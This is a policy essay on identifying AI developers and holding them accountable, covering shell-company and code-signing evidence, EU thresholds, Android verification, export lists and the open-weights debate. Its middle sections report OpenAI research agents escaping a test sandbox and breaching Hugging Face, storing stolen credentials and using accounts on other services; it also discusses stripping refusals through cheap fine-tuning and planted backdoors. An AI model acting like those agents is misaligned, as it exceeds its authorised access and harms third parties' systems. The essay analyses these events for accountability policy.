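Nobody appears to have measured how well identity checks work on AI developers. The best evidence comes from other fields, and it is discouraging.

In *Global Shell Games* (2012), Findley, Nielson and Sharman tested the rules against anonymous shell companies. A shell company does no real business, and criminals use such companies to hide who owns their money. Under international standards, firms that set up companies for clients should verify their clients' identities. The researchers posed as consultants and sent more than 7,400 emails to more than 3,700 of these firms in 182 countries, asking to form a company and keep its ownership confidential. They varied the emails at random, so that some appeared to come from low-risk customers and others hinted at corruption or links to terrorism.

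Of the firms that replied, 48% didn't ask for proper identification, and 22% didn't ask for any identity documents. Firms in rich countries, including the United States and Britain, did worse than those in tax havens. Reminding firms of the international rules made no clear difference, even when the email mentioned penalties. Offering to pay extra to avoid the rules made firms much less likely to ask for certified documents. Firms were more cautious with customers who seemed linked to terrorism.

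A dishonest customer needs only one careless firm. If 48% of replies are careless and a customer receives replies from five randomly chosen firms, the chance that at least one is careless is 1 − 0.52⁵, or 96%. The customer would then own a real company and could show its genuine incorporation papers to a cloud provider.

The researchers didn't complete the purchases, so some firms might have demanded documents later, and many countries have since tightened their rules. But the experiment suggests that a provider shouldn't treat a certificate of incorporation as proof of who is behind a company.

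Code-signing certificates are an even closer comparison with AI. Before issuing one, a certificate authority is supposed to verify the software maker's identity. Windows and antivirus programs may then be less likely to flag the maker's programs. *Certified PUP* (Kotzias, Matic and colleagues, 2015) examined 356,000 suspicious programs collected between 2006 and 2015 and separated malware from potentially unwanted programs, such as software that fills a computer with advertisements.

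Among the signed programs, 99.8% of the unwanted ones and 37% of the malware used certificates from a recognised authority. The makers of the unwanted programs evidently had little trouble passing the checks. Malware made up only 5% to 12% of the signed programs, which might mean the checks deterred its makers or that most of them didn't need a signature. The authorities had revoked only 17% of the malware makers' certificates and 15% of those for unwanted programs. A check is much less useful if nobody acts when a verified developer turns out to be dishonest.

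Some criminals avoid identity checks by stealing the signing keys of developers who have passed them. In *Certified Malware* (2017), Kim, Kwon and Dumitraş identified 189 malware samples with valid signatures. They concluded that most of the certificates belonged to legitimate developers whose keys had been stolen. In other cases, criminals had obtained certificates by impersonating real companies. *Issued for Abuse* (Kozák, Kwon and colleagues, 2018) described a market in which malware makers bought certificates from specialist sellers, and concluded that by 2017 buying had become more common than stealing certificates or applying for them directly. Since June 2023, industry rules have required developers to keep their signing keys on secure hardware, which should make theft harder but doesn't stop a seller from applying under a false identity.

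If hubs or registries began to favour verified developers, a similar trade in verified accounts would probably develop. An investigator who traced such an account might reach a real company that had nothing to do with the model.

Checks on the largest buyers of computing power should work better than these studies suggest. There are few such buyers, they spend millions of dollars, and they usually negotiate with sales staff. A provider can therefore meet them, trace their funding and investigate their owners. Egan and Heim also want government officials to make spot checks. Hardly any of these checks are practical for a customer who spends $20 on fine-tuning a model.

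Providers also need a reason to check properly, because refusing a customer costs them money. Egan and Heim write that American regulators didn't enforce banks' reporting duties from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied. In 1985, a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston led to a sharp increase in reports. Compliance has since become expensive, with one estimate putting the cost of fighting financial crime at $40.7 billion for American financial institutions in 2022.

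### What no checkpoint covers

The fine-tuner, the most worrying developer in the bank fraud, could avoid all of these checks without lying to anyone. One H100 running at 40% of its maximum speed could finish the training in about three and a half hours, and a high-end gaming card could finish it in about a day. An 8-billion-parameter model fits on such a card if the fine-tuner trains only a small set of added weights. A fine-tuner who owns the card doesn't need a cloud account and, because the base model is open-weight, doesn't need access to a closed model either.

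Quantizing the model takes even less computing power. The uploader needs somewhere to post the file, but a hub that requires a passport can't stop people from sharing it directly. Egan and Heim accept that their scheme would miss smaller models, including specialised ones that could assist work on chemical or biological weapons.

Identity checks also can't control copies that people already have. In February 2023 Meta announced its first Llama model and offered the weights only to researchers whose applications it approved. About a week later, someone posted a BitTorrent link on the message board 4chan that let anyone download the weights from other users' computers without applying to Meta.

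## What follows once a developer is identified

When the Llama weights appeared on 4chan, people already knew that Meta had made them, but knowing this did not help recover the copies. A known developer is accountable only if a rule holds it responsible for the harm and someone can enforce that rule.

### Several builders, one harm

Suppose the investigator in the bank fraud identifies everyone: the company that made the base model, the fine-tuner, the quantizer and the uploader. Someone still has to decide which of them is responsible for what.

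The EU's AI Act puts the main duties for a general-purpose model on its "provider". The one-third threshold for modifiers is a proxy for a broader test, which the law firm Freshfields describes as whether the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances".

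The base model in the bank fraud took about 7.2 × 10²³ operations to train, so the threshold for becoming a provider is 2.4 × 10²³. Another builder who continues training all the weights crosses it at 5 trillion tokens, a third of the original 15 trillion. If three builders in a row each use 4 trillion, they add 80% of the original training between them, but apparently none becomes a provider.

If a modifier doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the threshold is a third of 10²³ operations instead, or a third of 10²⁵ for a model with systemic risk. A builder who trains the same model on 1 trillion tokens uses 4.8 × 10²² operations, which is above the substitute threshold of 3.3 × 10²² but far below the threshold based on the actual figure. The builder therefore has more duties if the original company kept its training figures secret.

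The rule works reasonably well for large commercial derivatives. Cursor attributed about a quarter of Composer 2's computing power to its Kimi base, so it would have exceeded the threshold ninefold. But the rule handles the removal of safeguards badly, because removing a model's refusals takes little computing power and can do more harm than months of further training.

PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reports that the original developer stays responsible for its model when another company builds it into a product, unless the developer has explicitly excluded the EU market. These duties are regulatory, such as preparing technical documents, and don't determine who must repay the bank's customers.

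*Responsibility follows control* (dri.es), by the founder of the website software Drupal, argues that each party should answer for the choices it controlled. In the fraud, the company would answer for how it tested and released the base model, the fine-tuner for weakening the refusals, the hub for what it displayed about the file's origin, and the fraudster for the deception. This approach matches blame to conduct much better than a computing threshold does, but it is harder to apply because courts could reasonably disagree about whether the company should have expected fine-tuning to weaken the refusals.

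*We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI* argues against dividing responsibility. It proposes that whoever deploys a model be liable for the model's actions as if they were the deployer's own, whether or not the deployer was careless. This would give companies a strong reason to prevent harm instead of collecting paperwork to show they weren't at fault. It would do little in the bank fraud, where the fraudster deployed the model.

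### The available responses

| Response | Who can take it | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Correction | The developer | Users of downloaded copies have to install it |
| Takedown | A hub or cloud company, sometimes on a court's order | Copies elsewhere survive |
| Fine | A regulator | The developer must have broken a specific duty |
| Civil suit | Usually the victims, sometimes a state or campaign group | The claimant must prove a legal wrong, and the defendant must be able to pay |
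| Sanction | A national government | It hurts only those who need that country's goods, banks or customers |
| Prosecution | A public prosecutor | Serious charges usually require proof of a guilty state of mind |

The quickest responses are often voluntary. On 29 May 2024, three developers, two of them Stanford undergraduates, released Llama3-V, a model that handles images and text. They said it cost under $500 to train and performed comparably to the leading closed models, according to Plagiarism Today's *Stanford University Students Accused of Plagiarizing AI Model*. A GitHub user soon published a list of similarities between Llama3-V and MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, an open model from Tsinghua University and the Chinese company ModelBest.

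TechNode's *Stanford AI project authors apologize for plagiarizing Chinese large language model* (2024) reports that Llama3-V's code was very similar to MiniCPM's, with some variables renamed, and that its tokenizer contained special symbols invented by the Chinese team. Anyone could have copied those from public files. The best evidence came from ancient characters on bamboo slips, which the Chinese team had scanned and labelled by hand over several months. Zhang's later account describes them as oracle bone inscriptions. The team had never published this data, yet Llama3-V could read the characters and made the same mistakes as MiniCPM.

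The two students apologised on 3 June for failing to credit the Chinese researchers, as Times Higher Education's *Chinese media turns Stanford AI plagiarism into 'propaganda'* (2024) reports. A Tsinghua professor quoted in Shine's *Stanford AI team apologizes for plagiarizing Chinese university's model* said the team had by then deleted its repository and promotional articles. The affair lasted five days and did not require a court or regulator.

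Even so, it was hard to tell who on the team had done the copying. Yicai Global's *Stanford AI Team Says Sorry for Plagiarizing LLM Code* quotes one of the students as saying that the third developer wrote the code and hadn't answered their request for proof that it was original. Public pressure, which an anonymous uploader could have ignored, probably worked because the students had signed the model with their own names and had careers to protect.

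### How OpenAI came to be identified

The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026 is a better test of what identification achieves, because the developer, OpenAI, was rich, well known and subject to American courts. For more than a week, neither company knew that OpenAI's models were responsible.

OpenAI's models compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) and said it had reported the intrusion to law enforcement. The company knew that AI agents were responsible but not which model they used, or even whether it was a closed model with its safeguards defeated or an open-weight one.

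OpenAI describes its side of the events in its technical report. On 17 July, it contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected its data. Two days later, OpenAI's monitoring flagged unusual activity connected with a test, but nobody yet linked it to Hugging Face. On 20 July, staff found Hugging Face login credentials among files that OpenAI's agents had stored in an outside account. They told Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of those credentials after the intrusion. Hugging Face had also found the same account, and the name of an OpenAI server, in its own investigation. OpenAI (2026) publicly named its models on 21 July.

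The companies identified the source by comparing records, much as Anthropic used account data in its distillation accusations. Hugging Face didn't have the model's files, so it couldn't have used a signature or a lineage test. A register of developers wouldn't have helped either, because OpenAI was already well known. It is unclear whether Hugging Face could have traced the intrusion to OpenAI on its own, but an attacker who kept quiet would have been much harder to find.

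Hugging Face had contained the intrusion before it knew who was behind it. Identifying OpenAI as the developer allowed OpenAI to stop the cause. By 23 July, OpenAI reported that it had shut down all work using that family of research models and locked away the weights. On 25 July, it stopped training or running the main model and its derivatives. It also found that its agents had used accounts on four other services, and began notifying the owners.

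### What OpenAI has faced since

The clearest consequences so far have come from outside the courts. OpenAI used 3 million hours of graphics-chip time on its investigation. *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis* (Forlini, 2026) values that time at $4 million to $15 million, though OpenAI may have diverted computing power it already had. The company also slowed its research to improve security, and it had an upcoming stock market listing to protect.

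No regulator could easily fine OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach. California requires large developers to report certain safety incidents, but KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* says the law covers only incidents that injure or kill someone or cause catastrophic harm, and excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. New York's act, which allows fines of up to $3 million, had not yet taken effect. Alabama's attorney general has opened an investigation under consumer protection law, according to Reuters' *US State Launches Probe into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). A group of states that includes Alabama has also demanded that OpenAI stop such tests until it can show that it controls them.

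Hugging Face, the party with the most obvious claim, decided not to sue OpenAI. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI for complete records of what the models did and for computing power to build defences, according to TechSpot's *Hugging Face CEO isn't suing OpenAI*. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that he had already said he believed there was "no malicious intent".

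A nonprofit called Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued instead, on 29 September. Among other things, it is asking a California court to forbid OpenAI from knowingly accessing other people's computers without permission. *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) quotes LASST's founder as wanting "legal mechanisms that tie these harms back to a responsible human" or company. LASST wasn't the target of the intrusion, so it bases its claim on the work and resources it says it had to divert to the incident. OpenAI says the suit has no merit, according to *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026).

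The suit relies on a California law, in force since January 2026, that stops defendants from arguing that their AI caused the harm autonomously. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), the law applies to anyone who "developed, modified, or used" the AI. So unlike the EU's rule, it seems to cover a fine-tuner however little computing power they used. But it removes only that one defence, so a defrauded bank customer would still have to prove that the fine-tuner did something legally wrong and that this caused the loss.

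Proving a developer liable can take a long legal fight even when nobody disputes who made the model. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) reports that in February 2026 a California court coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI over psychological harm. The plaintiffs know that OpenAI made ChatGPT, but they still have to show that it was unreasonably dangerous and that it harmed them or their relatives.

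Prosecution is the hardest consequence to bring about. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorisation, and no court has decided how to judge intent when an AI system gains the access. Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), in *AI Gone Rogue*, think prosecutors could use a provision on recklessness, because OpenAI had switched off safeguards on a capable model that still had a route to outside networks. However, under the provision they quote, only the damage can be reckless, and the access itself must still be intentional.

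They also cite the 1991 appeal of Robert Morris, in which the court upheld his conviction over a self-replicating program that spread without further instructions from him. But Morris released his program on purpose, whereas OpenAI was trying to contain its agents. The law professor Ryan Calo doubts that a criminal case would succeed, according to Tech Policy Lab's *Legal gray area surrounds AI models launching cyberattacks, Co-Director says* (2026). British law may have a similar gap. Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face* asks whether recklessly releasing a system that can cause such harm should itself be an offence.

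Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute told KQED that if a foreign state had done the same thing deliberately, the likely result would be an indictment or sanctions. For either, the government would need evidence of who acted and with what intent. The US government has already restricted several Chinese AI companies, including Z.ai.

### Weights that nobody can recall

A government or developer can switch off a closed model almost at once. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a licence to give foreigners access to two of its models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) recounts that Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers worldwide.

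A developer cannot shut down downloaded copies of an open-weight model, because they run without contacting the developer, who usually has no list of who has them. Deleting the original from a hub only stops new downloads from that page, and anyone with a copy can upload it elsewhere. Withdrawing the licence makes further use unlawful but doesn't prevent it. Even on its own servers, OpenAI was still finding and shutting down a little-used version of its research model on 29 July, more than a week after it had identified the problem.

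Identifying the developer is still useful after a model is published, mainly for people who want to avoid harm. If a bank learns that its chat model derives from a flawed base model, it can stop using the model or add its own checks. The developer can publish a repaired version, but users and makers of derivatives must each choose to install it. Drupal's security team handles the same problem by keeping a flaw private while it prepares a fix, then publishing a warning and the fix together. A model developer could do the same if it knew how to reach the makers of important derivatives. These measures would not affect a fraudster who prefers the version with weak refusals.

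Model hubs and cloud companies can restrict users who won't comply voluntarily. In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) argues that a ban on a dangerous model could apply to companies such as Hugging Face, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which would make the model about as unattractive to ordinary businesses as other illegal goods. MacCarthy quotes the AI reporter Tony Peng, who objects that a US ban would stop only legitimate American users, while bad actors abroad would download the weights anyway.

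Who is right depends partly on the size of the model. At 4-bit precision each weight takes half a byte, so a model with 8 billion weights needs about 4 gigabytes of memory and runs on a laptop. Llama 3.1-405B needs about 200 gigabytes, more than almost any personal computer has, so many of its users have to rent machines. A ban enforced through cloud companies would make large models harder to use but barely affect the model in the bank fraud. Cloud companies would also have to recognise the banned model, though they usually can't see what their customers are running and someone may have renamed and quantized it.

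A developer that has suffered for one release may be more careful with the next. The legal threat is currently weak. Mishcon de Reya's *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026) notes that there is no precedent on whether a company is negligent if it releases an open-weight model that later enables a large attack. Until a court decides such a case, developers probably have more reason to fear losing customers, investors or government goodwill.

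### Developers beyond reach

MacCarthy thinks the real obstacle to enforcement is foreign companies and data centres, not open weights themselves. A court can rule against a developer abroad, but collecting any money it awards requires either assets in the court's own country or help from a court in the developer's country. Prosecutors need the other country to hand over the suspect, and many countries won't extradite their own citizens.

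MacCarthy suggests making compliance with safety rules a condition of access to the US market, and working with China on narrow shared interests. The two countries already cooperate against scam centres that target Americans, which is encouraging for cases like the bank fraud. But market access gives less leverage over open-weight models, because Americans can download them from developers that do no business in the United States.

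A developer who can be sued may still be unable to pay. Suppose 1,000 bank customers lost $8,000 each, and the fine-tuner was a small company with $40,000 left. Even if the customers won the full $8 million and there were no other creditors, they would get $40 each. The owners would normally not have to pay the rest, and could start another company. The threat of a large judgment also does little to deter developers with so little money.

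When a modified open-weight model causes harm, victims have a reason to sue the company that made the base model, which is easier to find than whoever modified it and more likely to have money or insurance. That company may also be the developer least at fault. If courts let such claims succeed too easily, careful companies would pay for harm caused by other people's modifications and might stop publishing weights.

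### Would rules on use or capability do more?

Mishcon de Reya argues that regulation should focus on dangerous capabilities and enforceable controls. The Hugging Face intrusion supports this. OpenAI was a known company with closed weights, so better containment would have prevented the harm but a more thorough identity check wouldn't have. Similarly, a bank that delays large transfers to new recipients protects its customers from a fraudster whichever model wrote the messages.

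Supporters of identification can reply that most of these rules still have to be enforced against someone. Anthropic, for example, wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. If a developer skips the test or lies about the result, the regulator has to know whom to punish. To enforce a rule against harmful use, the authorities have to find the user, although they may not need to find the developer.

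The reply is sound but doesn't apply to every rule. A hub could refuse to host any powerful model without a valid test result, even without knowing who uploaded it. For open-weight models, the test would have to measure what the model can do with its refusals removed, because someone will remove them. A regulator could have learned from such a test on GLM-5.3 that a version like Audnai's would be dangerous, while Z.ai could still withhold the weights.

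## Effects on small and foreign developers

Few buyers have the time or expertise to test every model. A hospital, a model hub or a government may instead rely on a list of approved developers or models. Critics fear that such lists protect large companies from competition more than they protect the public.

An approved list excludes every developer not on it, including unknown developers whom a blacklist would leave alone until someone added them. Approved lists are therefore a greater risk to small developers, but Chinese developers have so far had more trouble with American blacklists.

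### Why a list might favour large companies

The first argument against approved lists is that joining one costs small developers a larger share of their revenue, because much of the work is about the same whatever the developer's size. Suppose the paperwork, legal advice and a security audit cost $50,000 a year. That is 0.01% of revenue for a company that earns $500 million and 10% for one that earns $500,000, and a group of volunteers may have no revenue.

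Legislators can exempt small developers, as New York did by setting thresholds for revenue and computing power. Some signing tools, such as Sigstore, are also free. Cost is therefore a weak objection to lists that require only a signature and a name, but a strong one to lists that require audits or safety tests.

Exemptions from registration help small developers less if buyers treat registration as a sign of safety. A cautious bank might buy only from companies on New York's public list of registered developers, although registration doesn't show that a model is safe. A start-up too small to have to register would then lose the sale because of an exemption meant to help it. The law doesn't encourage buyers to do this, and the regulator could warn against it, but a purchasing department that wants a simple rule may ignore the warning. Relying on a list does sometimes protect people. Users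 who downloaded only from verified pages would have avoided the fake OpenAI Privacy Filter.

Established companies also tend to help write the criteria, because they have experts to spare. Even with good intentions, they may choose requirements they already meet, such as having a separate security team. The standard format for signing models is a reassuring counterexample, because established companies led the work but anyone can use the result for free. It is more worrying when one company writes the rules for a market it also competes in.

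Finally, a small developer may be unable to contest its removal from the list. A start-up with enough money for three months could go out of business during a six-month appeal, even if the appeal eventually succeeds. A fair procedure with deadlines would help, but the list's operator also has to be able to act quickly against malicious software. The authorities that issue code-signing certificates seem to have been too lenient, since they seldom revoked malware makers' certificates.

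Buyers' tendency to default to the list looks like the hardest of these problems to fix, because the list's designers don't control what buyers do.

### Android developer verification

Google's new identity check for Android app developers is the closest real test of these worries. It applies even to developers who never use Google's own app store. Google verifies who the developer is but doesn't examine the app. Frey (2025), in *A new layer of security for certified Android devices*, compares this to an airport ID check, which confirms a traveller's identity without examining their bags.

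Developers normally have to pay a fee, accept Google's terms, submit government identification, prove they hold the key that signs their apps, and list the apps' identifiers. Nextcloud (2026), a software company that opposes the plan, describes these requirements alongside an open letter it signed with more than 30 other organisations.

Google opened verification to all developers in March 2026 and began enforcing it on 30 September in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand. According to *Android's controversial new sideloading rules are officially here* (Keverenge, 2026), the first phase covers seven app stores, including Google Play and Samsung's Galaxy Store. *Android developer verification will reach every install source* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Google will extend verification to every country from January 2027 and then, over several months, to every source of apps.

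Google's main argument is that when it removes a harmful app, an anonymous developer can release another under a new name. Frey reports that Google found over 50 times more malware from apps installed from the internet than from apps on Google Play, where it has verified developers since 2023. Brazil's banking federation and government ministries in Indonesia and Thailand welcomed the plan.

The comparison is a good reason to be careful with apps from the internet, but it doesn't show how much identity checks help, because Google also reviews the apps in its store, and that may explain much of the difference. heise's *F-Droid* reports that F-Droid, a store for free and open-source apps, objects that malicious apps have repeatedly turned up on Google Play anyway.

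The registration requirement threatens F-Droid most. Volunteers write many of its apps, and F-Droid says it can neither force them to register nor take over their apps' identities. In 2025 it predicted that the requirement would "end the F-Droid project" as people know it. Some developers have refused to take part. The makers of NewPipe, a popular app for watching YouTube without advertisements, told users they wouldn't comply and explained how to get around the restriction, according to Mehta (2026), in *NewPipe, other open-source apps are preparing users for Google's sideloading crackdown*.

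The open letter's signatories say that large companies can absorb the costs more easily, that Google's existing reviews are opaque and offer little chance of appeal, and that Google would learn what its competitors are building. They point out that sanctions prevent Google from registering developers in some countries, so a student there could be shut out even if their app is harmless. The digital rights group EFF adds that registration could help Google keep its app-store monopoly. More than sixty organisations had signed the letter by late April 2026, according to an encyclopedia entry on the campaign, *Keep Android Open*.

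Google offers students and hobbyists a free account that doesn't require identification and lets them share their apps with up to 50 devices. Google raised this limit from 20, and it is enough for a class project but not for an app meant for the public. Google has also published instructions for registering apps distributed through open-source stores.

Users can still install unregistered apps through what Google calls the advanced flow. They turn on a hidden setting, enter their PIN or password, restart the phone and wait 24 hours. After that they can allow such apps for a week or indefinitely. The delay is meant to defeat fraudsters who pressure a victim over the phone into installing something immediately. Users can also install unregistered apps without a waiting period by connecting the phone to developer tools.

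The campaign group Keep Android Open calls the advanced flow a "deterrence mechanism" and notes that Google could tighten or remove it at any time. That concern is fair, but the group overstates its case when it says Google will block unregistered apps with "no opt-out", because the advanced flow is an opt-out. In an Android Authority poll, 82% of respondents called the procedure overkill or said it made Android less open. The respondents were readers of a site for Android enthusiasts, so the poll is weak evidence of what ordinary users think, and they are the people Google mainly wants to protect.

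By November 2026 developers had registered millions of apps, which Google says account for over 99% of Android installations worldwide. This suggests that most users will hardly notice the change. The figure is a much weaker guide to the effect on small developers, because a few popular apps account for most installations. If one app has a billion installations and 10,000 small apps have 500 each, the small ones make up only 0.5% of installations, so all 10,000 could disappear and Google's figure would still be above 99%.

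Neither Google nor its critics appear to have published counts of the malware prevented or the apps lost since September. The first phase was also a mild test. Google's *Frequently asked questions* confirms that the company doesn't enforce the requirement in stores outside the initial seven, so it won't fully affect F-Droid until 2027. *F-Droid's biggest update in a decade is coming despite Google's sideloading crackdown* (Mehta, 2026) reports that F-Droid was still operating in September 2026 and preparing its biggest update in a decade.

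A similar check for AI models would be easier to evade. Google can enforce its rule on the phone itself, because it controls software that runs on nearly every certified Android device. No company has that kind of control over all the computers that can run a model. If a model hub demanded identification, honest small developers would still bear the burden of verification, but the hub would gain less security than Google does.

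### Nationality as a stand-in for risk

For foreign developers, the larger problem may be their country of origin. The best-known example is the US Entity List, which requires suppliers to get a licence before sending American goods or technology to a listed company. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) describes these licences as hard to get.

In 2025 a committee of US officials approved blacklisting DeepSeek, the memory-chip maker CXMT and more than 100 other companies that officials considered security risks. A senior State Department official had told Reuters that DeepSeek supported China's military and intelligence operations. But in June 2026 Reuters reported that the Trump administration had held off listing the companies. *US holds off blacklisting China's DeepSeek*, the Reuters report carried by the Miami Herald, attributes the delay to the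 administration's wish to avoid escalating tensions with Beijing.

At that point the US government hadn't updated the Entity List since October 2025, the longest gap in over a decade, according to Malay Mail's *DeepSeek, CXMT among Chinese firms awaiting US Entity List action* (2026). One source told Reuters that officials had marked suppliers for Russian drones recovered in Poland for listing but had not added them. Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Lin Jian objected to the list itself, accusing the United States of overstretching national security to contain Chinese companies, according to the state newspaper Global Times' *US reportedly moves to hold off blacklisting DeepSeek* (2026).

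The delay shows that a company's absence from the Entity List is poor evidence that officials consider it safe. Departments can also treat the same company differently. On 8 June, while CXMT's addition to the Entity List was still pending, the Pentagon named it on a separate list of Chinese military companies. TechInsights' *Compliance Monitor Commentary* (2026) counts 188 entities on that list and notes that a related procurement ban took effect on 30 June. American defence contractors and their suppliers must check their products against the list, so a rule aimed at foreign companies also creates paperwork for small domestic ones.

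The Commerce Department added seven more companies to the Entity List in November, all in Singapore, Malaysia or Thailand, including the data-centre company Megaspeed. Officials cited a "significant risk of these entities being or becoming involved in the diversion" of advanced chips, but didn't allege that any diversion had occurred, as Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) points out. One of the seven, Apex, belongs to Alibaba. *US blacklists Alibaba’s Singapore unit Apex over its Megaspeed ties* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Alibaba denied that Apex had diverted restricted chips and said it would fight the decision. Unlike Alibaba, a small company in the same position might not be able to afford to fight.

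These measures all concern trade with companies, but the administration has also considered one aimed at the models themselves. In November 2026, Reuters reported that the Treasury and the White House science office had discussed requiring American companies to disclose on their websites that they use Chinese AI models. *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, a republished copy of the Reuters report (2026), describes this as a way to discourage use of the models without banning them. It was unclear whether the idea would become a formal rule.

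Airbnb uses Alibaba's Qwen in its customer service. The company has said that it relies overwhelmingly on American models and runs its few Chinese ones through approved American providers, which keep the data separate. Chinese models are hard to avoid because they are cheap and perform well. In October 2026, the three most used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to AI models, were Chinese. Even a US government website used an Alibaba model to help people search proposed regulations.

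A disclosure rule would also have to define what counts as a Chinese model. Cursor's Composer 2, for example, is built on a Chinese base model, but Cursor says it did most of the training itself. If the rule covered models derived from Chinese ones, it would fall most heavily on developers who are honest about their base model. If it didn't, a company could avoid it by lightly fine-tuning a Chinese model.

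The security case for considering a model's origin is strongest when customers use the developer's own online service, because the developer receives whatever they type. The case is weaker when customers download the model's weights.

| Concern | Developer's own online service | Weights on the user's own server |
|---|---|---|
| The developer sees users' data | Yes, unless the data is encrypted or removed first | Not unless the user's software sends it out |
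| The developer planted a backdoor | Possible | Possible |
| The model helps with dangerous requests | Users can test for this | Users can test for this and add their own filters |
| The developer cuts off access | Takes effect at once | Existing copies keep working |

John Moolenaar, who chairs the House select committee on China, argues that risks remain even when American companies run Chinese models on their own computers. The best support for his argument is the possibility of backdoors. Testers may never activate a backdoor if they don't know its trigger, so it makes sense to ask whether the developer, or a government with power over the developer, has a motive to plant one. Some officials also worry that American companies will become dependent on Chinese models. If China stopped publishing new models, existing copies would keep working but gradually fall behind.

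For most other risks, a developer's nationality is a poor substitute for examining the model. CircleID's *Open-Weight AI* cites a test in which the nonprofit SaferAI found that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive-security or biological tasks it tried. The test is the evidence of this serious weakness, and an American open-weight model with its refusals removed would pose the same problem. GLM-5.2 has also been useful to defenders, although Z.ai is on the Entity List. After the Hugging Face intrusion, which involved an American model that OpenAI had failed to contain, closed American tools refused to analyse the attacker's code. Investigators instead used GLM-5.2 to review more than 17,000 actions, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic won’t defend open weights*.

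A sensible compromise would be to give a model's origin heavy weight where a backdoor could do great damage, such as in weapons or power stations, and little weight elsewhere. A shop that uses a downloaded Chinese model to answer questions about delivery times faces little risk from the Chinese government.

### The open-weights letter

Restrictions on Chinese models also affect small American developers, many of whom build on someone else's model because they can't afford to train one from scratch. In late July 2026, while Washington was debating such restrictions, 25 companies published a letter called "Open Weights and American AI Leadership". Nvidia, Meta and Microsoft were among the first to sign, and OpenAI, Google and SpaceX joined over the following weekend.

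The signatories asked American policymakers not to place extra restrictions on open-weight models. They argued that open weights increase competition, give customers more control, and reduce dependence on a few providers. They also expected models to become more secure if more people could examine them. These are good arguments for small developers, who can adapt an open-weight model without asking permission. But running the largest models still takes expensive chips.

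Anthropic did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, responded that the company had never advocated a ban and that open-weight models without dangerous capabilities were "a public good". SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026) reports that Amodei instead wanted controls on chip exports, measures against large-scale distillation, and safety tests for all sufficiently powerful models, whether open or closed. His main worry is that nobody can recall published weights.

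The two sides disagree less than the public argument suggested, since both oppose a blanket ban. They differ over whether a developer should have to pass a test before publishing a very powerful model, and whether such a test would be an unfair restriction.

Both sides also have money at stake. Nvidia sells the chips used to run open-weight models, so it gains when more organisations run their own. Microsoft rents out computing power, and Meta publishes open-weight models itself. Anthropic sells access to closed models that compete with free ones. Anthropic also had a specific grievance, because the White House had accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model to build the open-weight Kimi K3. The investor Bill Gurley attributed Anthropic's reluctance to its "corporate economic strategy". These interests don't show that either side is wrong, but they are a reason to judge both sides'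 arguments on their merits.

Critics also accused Anthropic of inconsistency. It had called the government's June order on foreigners' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 disproportionate, saying that other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, already offered the capability that worried officials. Around 100 cybersecurity leaders demanded that the government reverse the order, which they said had taken the best models away from defenders. Supporters of open weights make much the same argument about banning Chinese models.

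The positions are compatible, however, because Anthropic wanted to keep selling access to models it could still monitor and switch off, not to publish their weights. But the June order does show a drawback of restrictions based on nationality. Americans lost access to the models too. One day later, Z.ai launched GLM-5.2 and cited the order as evidence that customers couldn't rely on American models, and its shares rose 33%.

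### Designing a fairer list

The three existing lists below differ in who runs them and what they measure, but none depends on an independent test of the product.

| | Android verification | US Entity List | New York's register |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Google | A committee of federal officials | Legislators set the thresholds and a state regulator runs it |
| Basis | The developer's identity | The company's conduct or expected conduct | Computing power and revenue |
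| Main effect | Apps from unregistered developers become harder to install | Suppliers need a licence to export American goods to the company | The developer must disclose its owners and contacts |

The easiest improvement is to publish exact criteria. A developer can check whether it has used 10²⁶ operations in training, but a company can't easily check whether officials see a "significant risk" that it will become involved in smuggling. Evaders can use exact criteria to stay just outside the rules, as the customers who split their cash deposits did, which is a reason for the operator to keep some discretion over blacklists. Entry requirements for an approved list should still be exact, because honest applicants need to know what to prepare.

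Testing models instead of checking who made them would be fairer to foreign and little-known developers, but it could cost small developers more. If a safety test costs $20,000, a small developer that releases ten fine-tuned models a year would owe $200,000, whereas an identity check might cost it one modest fee. The tests should therefore apply only to models powerful enough to do serious harm, and public funding could cover them for developers with little revenue. Testers could also publish each result with the hash of the model's files, so that nobody pays to test the same files twice. A quantized copy would still need at least a shorter test of its own for dangerous capabilities.

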